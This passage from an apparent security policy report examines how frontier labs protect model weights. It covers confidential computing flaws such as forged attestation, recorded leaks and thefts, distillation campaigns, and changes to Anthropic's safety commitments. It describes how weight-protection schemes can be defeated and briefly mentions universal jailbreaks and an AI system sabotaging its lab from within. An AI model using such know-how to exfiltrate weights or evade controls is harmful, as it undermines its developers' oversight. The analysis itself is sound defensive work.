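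The 64-megabyte result overstates the protection because the test attack simply tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a correct answer. At 64 megabytes there are 32 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10^35 ways. A better attacker would look for signs that two pieces belong together, as people do with a jigsaw. The scattered weights are still unencrypted, and Brown and colleagues' success in undoing a different kind of rearrangement suggests that an attacker may be able to put them back in order. The developers claim only to make theft more expensive.

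A frontier model would have many more pieces, making blind guessing even less practical, but it would also run across far more chips than the developers tested. Disguising memory also does nothing against an attacker who has taken over the lab's server and can read the map.

### Confidential computing and its flaws

Confidential computing, RAND's SL4 defence against an intruder who controls the server, depends on attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the software running inside its protected area. The lab releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the report matches software it has approved. Attestation doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that exposes the weights.

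Confidential computing now causes a fairly small loss of speed when running finished models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 chips, which shrank as the chips handled more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, compared with 30–40% with standard software. The loss during training was 10–13%.

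Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine, which makes their figures fairly credible. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting communication, while calculation was hardly slower. They tested a single server with eight chips, so a frontier model spread over many servers might slow down more. They also assumed the protection was secure and didn't test it against attacks.

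The protection has a gap on the AI chip. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in the chip's memory, but *CloakLM* describes that memory as readable except for access controls. *CloakLM*'s description fits better with Asad and Grunseid's own list of what gets encrypted, which covers the connections to and between the chips. Someone who could probe the memory directly might therefore recover the weights.

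Researchers have also broken the protection on ordinary processors, which AI chips rely on for part of their attestation. SecurityWeek reports that a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including in Nvidia's attestation system. A lab might then send the decryption key for its weights to an unprotected machine.

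This attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access. Intel (2025) responded that its technology was never meant to stop such physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a similar attack to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can fix, but notes that closely guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. By contrast, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret, used to derive other keys, from AMD's older Milan server processors.

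These findings apply directly to frontier data centres in one respect, because the researchers attacked commercial server processors. Confidential computing can still help a lab that guards its own building a lot, mainly against remote hackers. But a lab that rents its chips must still trust the provider's staff, which the technology was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

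Gekker and colleagues describe a design, which they call a secure weight module, for the sealed device that RAND proposed for SL5. The module would do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case, and its hardware would have no command for reading the weights. It would contain no operating system or general-purpose software, so an attacker would have much less to exploit, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the design has certain security properties.

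The hardware security modules that guard encryption keys contain fairly simple electronics, but an AI module needs a powerful chip that gets hot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies cooling as a problem for any case enclosing such a chip, since heat has to escape without creating a weak point in the seal. The report also suggests memory that wipes itself when it detects tampering.

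The model's size is another difficulty. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the two-terabyte model in the worked example would need at least 11 of them. The case would have to enclose all the chips, or several modules would have to exchange data over connections as secure as the case.

Gekker and colleagues aim for the module to slow a model by less than 10%, which is a target rather than a measured result. They cite industry estimates that developing tamper resistance that can withstand states takes 18 months to four years, and they think a complete module is probably several years from production. The version they outline writes the weights once and then only runs the model. This suits a finished model, but one still in training would need some other protection because its weights change constantly.

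Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving customers less detail, withholding the model's reasoning and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider the problem unsolved for many uses. Cryptographers spent decades establishing which operations a key-storage module can safely perform, and nobody has done the equivalent work for a device that answers questions in ordinary language.

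## Recorded thefts, breaches and espionage cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. The cases that have surfaced since then involve documents, source code, an alleged hidden recorder and unauthorized use of a model. No lab or court has confirmed in any of these cases that a thief copied a frontier model's weights.

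The finding depends on what counts as theft. In 2023 and 2024, model weights from two companies became public without the companies' consent, apparently through people who had received the files with permission. Most people would call these leaks. Proven thefts from AI companies have involved material that is smaller and easier to carry than a weights file.

### Break-ins

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and it did not tell the FBI, because it believed the hacker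 was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Outsiders can't check whether that belief was correct, and some states use private hackers. The loss also mattered, because a forum where researchers talk freely about methods is much like the chat channel in RAND's example of a lab without security rules, where someone pastes in a whole training recipe. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on lab security, cites the breach as evidence that lapses at frontier labs are not new.

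Bengio and colleagues mention another breach, an infiltration of Microsoft's email. In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that researchers from the start-up Cathedral had got into some of its business systems. Much of a company's staff needs access to email, chat and business software, so these systems are easier targets than a server that only a few dozen people can reach.

### The Google engineer

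The best-documented insider case is Linwei Ding's. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines and network cards built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. They held the know-how for building a data centre to train models, but the charges don't involve any model weights.

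Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and he pitched it to investors in Beijing that November. He also circulated a document claiming that the company had experience with Google's computing platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

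Google at first detected only the last of Ding's uploads, which he made in December 2023 while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. On about December 29, Google learned of his pitch to investors, searched the logs of his network activity and found the earlier uploads. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* correctly credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft, but the company did not find the earlier uploads until 19 months after they began.

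Google already had many of the protections that RAND recommends. It logged file transfers, looked for unusual behaviour, limited network access from China and restricted sensitive files to staff whose work involved them. That restriction could not have kept Ding out, because his work involved those files. Google also had an automatic alert for an employee who enters a building in one place and logs in from another. On three days while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office to make it look as though he was there. The alert evidently didn't expose this, since Google discovered it from camera footage about three weeks later.

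A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence of this, but he let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

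The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* stated in January that the trial evidence showed Ding intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The indictment bases the link to the state on a presentation that cited national AI policy, an application to a Shanghai talent programme and a memo about selling to public bodies. All three date from November and December 2023, more than six months after the main uploads ended, which probably made it harder to prove what Ding intended while he was copying.

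On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried up to ten years. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports restitution of more than $189,000, slightly more than a year's salary at the job Rongshu had offered. It also reports a $25,000 fine, but Miller (2026) reports a $2,500 fine in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

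In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The law doesn't require a link to a government, which prosecutors had failed to prove. Sanctions are a decision by officials, so they don't establish that the investors knew where Zhisuan's technology came from.

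Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This is hardly reassuring for Google, because the engineer still copied files for almost a year with no proven help from a state, and the company might have missed the uploads for longer if he hadn't advertised his plans to investors.

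### Disputes between labs, and an arrest at OpenAI

Labs also accuse one another of theft. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that it was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this and accused Musk of harassment. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file an amended one. xAI had alleged that employees took things when they left, but hadn't shown that OpenAI encouraged them to do so or used what they took.

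Musk co-founded OpenAI and has been fighting it in court over other matters, which is a reason for some caution about his company's complaint. When a lab hires a rival's researcher, it lawfully gets much of what that person remembers. So even if a complaint is well founded, an outsider can rarely tell whether a later improvement came from memory, a stolen file or the lab's own work.

A more recent case looks more like traditional spying. TechSpot reported that authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, as one would expect, since a recorder picks up conversations and can't copy a model. Bugging a building from inside is one of the six routes that RAND added when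 it turned from protecting weights to protecting ideas.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, lists the alleged bug among the cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to spying by states. The arrest doesn't establish that a state was involved. If the engineer did hide a recorder, it could also have been for a competitor or some private reason.

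The other two cases on the list are further from theft. In one, a Russian was charged with stalking staff at Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military. Palantir doesn't build frontier models, and stalking is a different offence, though a spy might also follow employees to find people to recruit or threaten. The other case involves Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The Next Web reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, though that may be a separate matter. Chip smuggling doesn't reveal a lab's secrets, but it could supply the chips a thief needs to run stolen weights.

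Constantin also quotes a filing that Anthropic made before it listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic stated that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Companies list many hypothetical risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this statement describes something that had already happened, and investors could sue if it were false. That makes it some of the best evidence that people have tried to get hired at a frontier lab under false identities. The statement does not show how many there were, who sent them or whether any succeeded, and some may have wanted only the salary.

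### Partners, customers and mistakes

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall the ones people had already saved. It released later Llama models openly.

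The leak was predictable from the number of people involved. If a company gives a file to 1,000 people and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping it private, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 37%. Meta was also relying on a licence, and limits on outbound data and guarded servers cannot protect a file its owner has already sent out.

A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The copy had a watermark, so Mistral could presumably prove that the model was its own. Neither this model nor LLaMA was the most capable of its day, and both companies had already shared the files with outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a lab can guard a file it keeps to itself.

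Partners can also expose a model without having its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* summarises news reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a third-party contractor's access. This reportedly happened on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered the model to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic was limiting access largely because Mythos was so good at hacking.

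Using a model in this way is much less serious than stealing it, because the weights stay on the lab's servers, the safeguards still apply and the lab can cut off access once it notices. But an intruder who wants help with one attack may need access for only a short time. The case also shows that it is not enough to count the people who can read the weights, since a contractor who cannot read them may still be able to let others use the model.

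Anthropic had already exposed some of its own information by mistake the month before. A badly configured publishing system revealed Mythos Preview's existence earlier than the company intended, and later in March the company made public the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That code isn't enough to run a Claude model, but competitors can learn from it how Anthropic gets a model to do long programming tasks.

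### Distillation by Chinese developers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require a break-in. Labs often distill their own models to make smaller ones. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model on a large scale, in breach of the terms of service and often through false accounts. The law on this is less settled than the law on stealing files, so these campaigns should be counted separately from Ding's thefts.

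Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were behind large campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made a similar accusation in April. On September 8, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory describes which models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far.

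According to MeriTalk, the agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Anthropic has given more detail about three of the campaigns. Just Security reports that MiniMax's was the largest, with more than 13 million exchanges aimed mainly at programming, while Moonshot focused on reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades to train its own model.

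Grading is particularly hard to prevent. A lab can hide its model's reasoning or shorten its answers, but a grade may be a single number, and teachers, programmers and companies testing products routinely ask for grades. Watching for suspicious patterns of questions is more promising, provided the lab can tell when many accounts belong to the same customer.

Anthropic found that the developers bought access through commercial intermediaries, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Bans may raise the cost of a campaign without ending it.

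The cost is low to begin with. At the price RAND cited in 2024, half a cent per thousand tokens, ten billion tokens cost $50,000. The best models cost more, and intermediaries take a cut, but even at 20 times that price the total would be $1 million, compared with the $78 million it cost to train GPT-4.

The agencies conclude that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. The public figures don't establish this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens from American models would be less than 1% of that. A small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, and the campaigns Anthropic described targeted those skills. But the number of requests a developer made doesn't show how much it benefited. The agencies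 may have better evidence that they haven't made public.

Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and copying is a more comfortable explanation for them than rivals having learned to build good models cheaply. But a lab can see its own traffic, and its record of millions of requests through false accounts is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between two models.

The American response has mostly consisted of warnings. In April the government promised to share information with the labs, help develop good practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. A Lawfare article described these steps as underwhelming. It quotes a letter about a further campaign only weeks later, which warned that distillation would bring Chinese companies closer to Mythos Preview's hacking ability and turn American research spending into a subsidy for competitors.

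A thief who steals a model's weights gets the complete model at once, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about, and can skip the research behind it, as Gekker and colleagues point out. A developer who distils a model gets only an imitation, limited to what the developer's questions covered. Distillation also requires a reasonably good model to start with, and the engineers and chips to train it further, so it suits companies like the six in the advisory but is beyond most criminals.

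A distilled imitation is in some ways more useful than a copied model. A company can sell it openly, because it has its own architecture and weights and the original lab can't claim it as a copied file. The company can also make it smaller and cheaper to run than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios. He was right to say "appear", since a distilled model can do well on familiar tests and worse on work its training didn't cover.

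Distillation can also spread dangerous abilities. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that it transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the distilled model once its developer publishes it. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so he was speaking for some of the affected companies. The developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards, but users can remove them if it publishes the weights. Anyone can then get some of the capabilities that a thief would otherwise have to steal the original model's weights to obtain.

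### Thefts that stay hidden

The cases differ in what was lost, but also in how the public came to hear of them.

| Case | Route | What others obtained | How it became public | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Hacker, said to be a private individual | Details of its technology | Press report over a year later | No public charges |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Someone passed on files shared with researchers | Weights | Files posted online | No public charges |
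| Mistral, 2024 | Customer's employee | Weights of an older model | Files posted online, then confirmed by Mistral | No public charges |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Google employee | Over 1,000 files on chips and data centres | Google learned of his pitch to investors | Convicted of theft, cleared of espionage; appealing |
| xAI's suits, 2025 | Departing employees, allegedly | Confidential files, allegedly | xAI's complaints | First complaint against OpenAI dismissed; xAI allowed to amend |
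| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractor's access | Use of the model | Press reports | No public charges |
| OpenAI conference room, October 2026 | Employee, allegedly | Possibly recorded conversations | Arrest | Pleaded not guilty |
| Distillation, since 2024 | Customer accounts, many of them fraudulent | Answers used as training data | Statements by labs and US agencies | Accusations by government and labs |

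In several of these cases, the people responsible did things that were easy to notice. Whoever leaked LLaMA posted it on a public message board. Ding promoted his company at an investor conference. The distillers sent millions of requests to servers that keep records. A state that copied weights for use in its own laboratories would have no reason to act so visibly.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is therefore much better evidence against theft by criminals or activists than against theft by capable states. If a criminal or activist who steals weights has a 70% chance of becoming known, because the thief wants to sell or publish them, the chance that two such thefts would both stay secret is 9%. If a capable state has a 10% chance of becoming known, the chance that five such thefts would all stay secret is about 59%. The 70% and 10% figures are guesses, but the second fits what national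 security experts told RAND about how rarely such attacks become public.

A lab may also choose not to disclose a theft. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, and outsiders learned of it only because people told a newspaper. OpenAI may have had sound reasons, but any company that discloses a breach risks alarming customers and investors, and may also reveal to the intruder what it has noticed. Even an open lab can't report a theft that its monitoring missed. Google's logs contained the evidence against Ding for months before anyone looked.

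These delays make the most recent period the hardest to judge. If a breach typically takes a year or more to become public, the lack of any known theft of model weights in 2026 is still weak evidence that none occurred.

Accusations can make the problem look larger than it is. In the spring of 2026, a list of Chinese government espionage cases against AI companies would have included Ding's, based on a unanimous jury verdict, but by September including it would have been wrong. The xAI complaint and the alleged bug at OpenAI have had far less scrutiny in court, and the claims in the distillation advisory have not had to meet a criminal court's standard of proof.

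Better evidence of past state thefts may take a very long time to appear. If a thief ever put a stolen model on sale, its response to a secret passphrase might reveal the theft. Otherwise, the most likely sources are defectors, captured files and retired officials. The full story of Crypto AG, which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought in 1970, did not come out until 2020.

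## Written commitments, legal duties and whether they were kept

Most frontier labs have a safety framework, a document that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one. A company can't easily hide changes to its published promises, whereas a theft can stay secret for decades. Comparing successive versions of a framework shows what the company was willing to promise about theft, though not whether its defences work. The promises mostly concern weights, and research insights get much less attention.

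### Anthropic's standard for stopping most thieves

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the other labs had anything similar. The company promised to have certain sets of protections in place if a model reached certain abilities, and called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Despite the similar name, it is not the same as RAND's SL3.

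The 2023 version aimed to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a rewrite in October 2024 clarified which attackers the standard covered. It also dropped a promise to protect models at the lower level, ASL-2, against distillation, because those models weren't yet dangerous enough to need it. US agencies date the Chinese distillation campaigns to at least late 2024, so Anthropic dropped the promise at about the time it became relevant. Dropping it made some sense in a policy about catastrophic harm, but it left the company with no written commitment to protect its commercial lead.

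Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the security standard as the company first applied it. The goal was to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights". It covered attackers such as criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and states using broad, untargeted methods. It didn't cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources and could build new attacks from zero-days.

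To show it met the standard, Anthropic had to map the threats, follow recognised security frameworks and plan for independent tests by expert attackers. It expected that roughly 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks.

Under the policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company would first try an interim measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that was impossible, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely, but they gave its managers a good reason to finish the security work on time.

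### The exception for insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote in its list of changes to the policy.

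The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A junior engineer with no training in espionage therefore counts as sophisticated if the job allows such a request. Because the standard makes an exception for sophisticated insiders, it does not cover the employees who could steal the weights most easily. Linwei Ding's work at Google included access to the files he copied, so someone in his position would fall under the exception if the files were weights.

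Anthropic's changelog gives two reasons for the change. First, ASL-3 is mainly meant to prevent large numbers of people from using a dangerous model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a reusable trick for getting past a model's refusals, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they didn't greatly affect the risk. Second, for models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic was worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

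The jailbreak comparison is partly reasonable, because many people try to get past a model's refusals and few are in a position to steal it. But one thief can supply any number of users by publishing the file, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. The argument about models that can do AI research is weaker, because Version 2.2 itself required the ASL-3 security standard for them, which would be odd if their theft hardly mattered. A stolen model that can do research is also more useful to a rival than one that can't.

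AI Lab Watch, a site that compares the labs' safety policies, presumes that Anthropic added the exception at the last minute because it had to meet its standard and couldn't meet the old version of it. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since a company may also discover that a rule is badly drafted when it first has to apply it.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly supports the critics. In it, the company wrote of sophisticated insiders and the most capable states that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we’ve currently achieved". In 2025 the company had argued that it did not need to stop these insiders at ASL-3. By its own account nine months later, it also couldn't stop them. Both can be true, but the changelog gave only the first reason, which reflected better on the company.

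AI Lab Watch also objects that the exception weakens protection against outsiders. Many attackers can hack an employee's account, so a lab that can't stop its own employees may not be able to stop someone who has taken over one of their accounts. This is probably right for a lab that uses ordinary passwords. It is less clear for one that requires a physical key, an approved device and a colleague's consent, because a remote hacker has to get around all three, while an employee already has the key and the device and needs only the consent.

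The disagreement is largely about how many people the exception covers. Anthropic says relatively few employees might be capable of theft, while AI Lab Watch thinks the exception probably includes many insiders. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of people who may request access, which would give a thief little help in choosing whom to approach.

Leaving insiders out also makes it harder for staff to report weak security as a breach of the policy. Security-minded staff can judge a lab's defences by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. An employee who found an easy way to do it had good grounds to report a breach under the old wording, but under the new wording the company could reply that the standard didn't cover theft by insiders.

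### The promise to stop states

Anthropic intended ASL-4, rather than ASL-3, to stop a determined state. It said in version 2.2 that ASL-4 "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". ASL-4 would become the minimum once a model could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning that AI was greatly speeding up AI progress. Anthropic also expected to require it for models that substantially helped moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It left the controls to be specified in a later version.

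That version never came. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the state-level promise to the industry list. For AI that automates research, Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use stolen weights to make a catastrophe much more likely. It thinks this would probably take "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". But Anthropic says of all its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

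The company's own plan for such models is less specific. The company promises to research unusual ways of resisting the best-resourced attackers, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, and use AI systems to search those records for suspicious behaviour. For models that could help design new biological or chemical weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

Even the industry recommendation may fall short of its own aim. SL4 isn't designed to stop the few operations that leading states care about most, and a model that could automate AI research would be a likely target of one. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the required security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime.

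Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in the announcement of version 3.0. It said it had implemented ASL-3 alone and at a reasonable cost, but thought the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. It also said governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold. The company could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

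The RAND citation isn't a perfect fit, because it concerns SL5, a harder standard than the SL4 that Anthropic recommends. RAND never called SL4 impossible. The collective-action argument is stronger. If a careful lab pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful lab loses its influence over what happens.

However, the old policy was more conditional than the new one suggests. AI Lab Watch quotes a clause that applied if a rival passed a threshold without similar protections. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but it would have had to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act. The new policy made this exception the normal rule.

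Part of the old promise remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in highly capable models, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if there is strong evidence that all of them have good ones. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where no lab is clearly ahead and none can see how well the others protect their weights.

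Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The commentator Zvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. GovAI's point about candour is persuasive, but a promise the company expected to find hard to keep had also pressured it to try. Anthropic itself credits the old policy with making it develop stronger safeguards.

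### A promise withdrawn before it fell due

Anthropic withdrew the ASL-4 promise before announcing that any model had reached the trigger, so strictly speaking it did not break the promise. It has since redefined the trigger several times. Under version 3.4, the trigger is reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the overall rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times more effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times more effective, since two years of progress would fit into one.

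Version 3.4 also settles a case that the earlier wording left open. If AI tools made research dramatically faster but other sources of progress shrank enough that the overall rate stayed the same, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. That is sensible for detecting acceleration but less so for deciding how well to guard the weights, because a thief would gain a tool that makes research dramatically faster whether or not the lab's total progress had sped up.

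As of August 2026, Anthropic still judged that its models couldn't replace its researchers. It uses an internal test in which a model has to find the causes of technical problems that its staff have already solved. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the best reported score was 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace research staff.

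Anthropic now sets out most of its security plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. Its record on them is fairly good, but in May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on general improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the first phase by building prototypes of isolated working environments, though it had not focused on physical security to match.

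Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target for its main programme of security improvements is July 1, 2027, and it would count completing a "strong majority" of the list as success. If its faster forecast is right, the model most worth stealing could exist months before the company finishes the work, which is more worrying than the delay.

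### The August 2026 risk report

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and has an appendix on weight security. According to a security blogger's account, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

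The February report had made much the same exclusions, so the declared scope of the protection had not grown in six months, although the models had become considerably more capable. Zvi considers the exclusion of states unacceptable for this reason, and writes that it would be extremely bad if someone stole Anthropic's latest internal model, which the report calls Model 2. Keeping a lab's best model off the market protects it from distillation and misuse by customers, but not from theft by a state that gets into the lab's servers.

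Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. According to ai.rud.is, the report gives several reasons: new computing sites come online with uneven security, models improve faster than defences, and closing other routes makes theft more attractive. If customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to exploit a model's abilities as a customer, stealing the weights becomes worth more effort. Labs should still close the other routes, but they should expect some attackers to switch to stealing weights.

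Companies rarely state so plainly whom they can't stop. Anthropic's statement is also more believable than a claim to be secure, because the company has little to gain from exaggerating its weakness. Its list of ten controls is harder to assess. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and did not identify which six. The company has good reason not to tell thieves where a control is weak, but outsiders therefore can't judge from the public version how well it meets even the standard it has kept.

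The report also contains evidence that a lab can fail to meet its own standard without noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rate model answers for Anthropic used its models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people had this access, over roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

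This was a failure of protection against misuse, not theft, and nobody took any weights. It began in the month that Anthropic activated ASL-3 and lasted almost a year, although the company was trying to comply. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later raised the risk level in its February assessment from very low to low. Anthropic had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk.

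An independent reviewer might have asked about those platforms, but the August report did not need outside review. Version 3.4 requires it only when a report has significant redactions and covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

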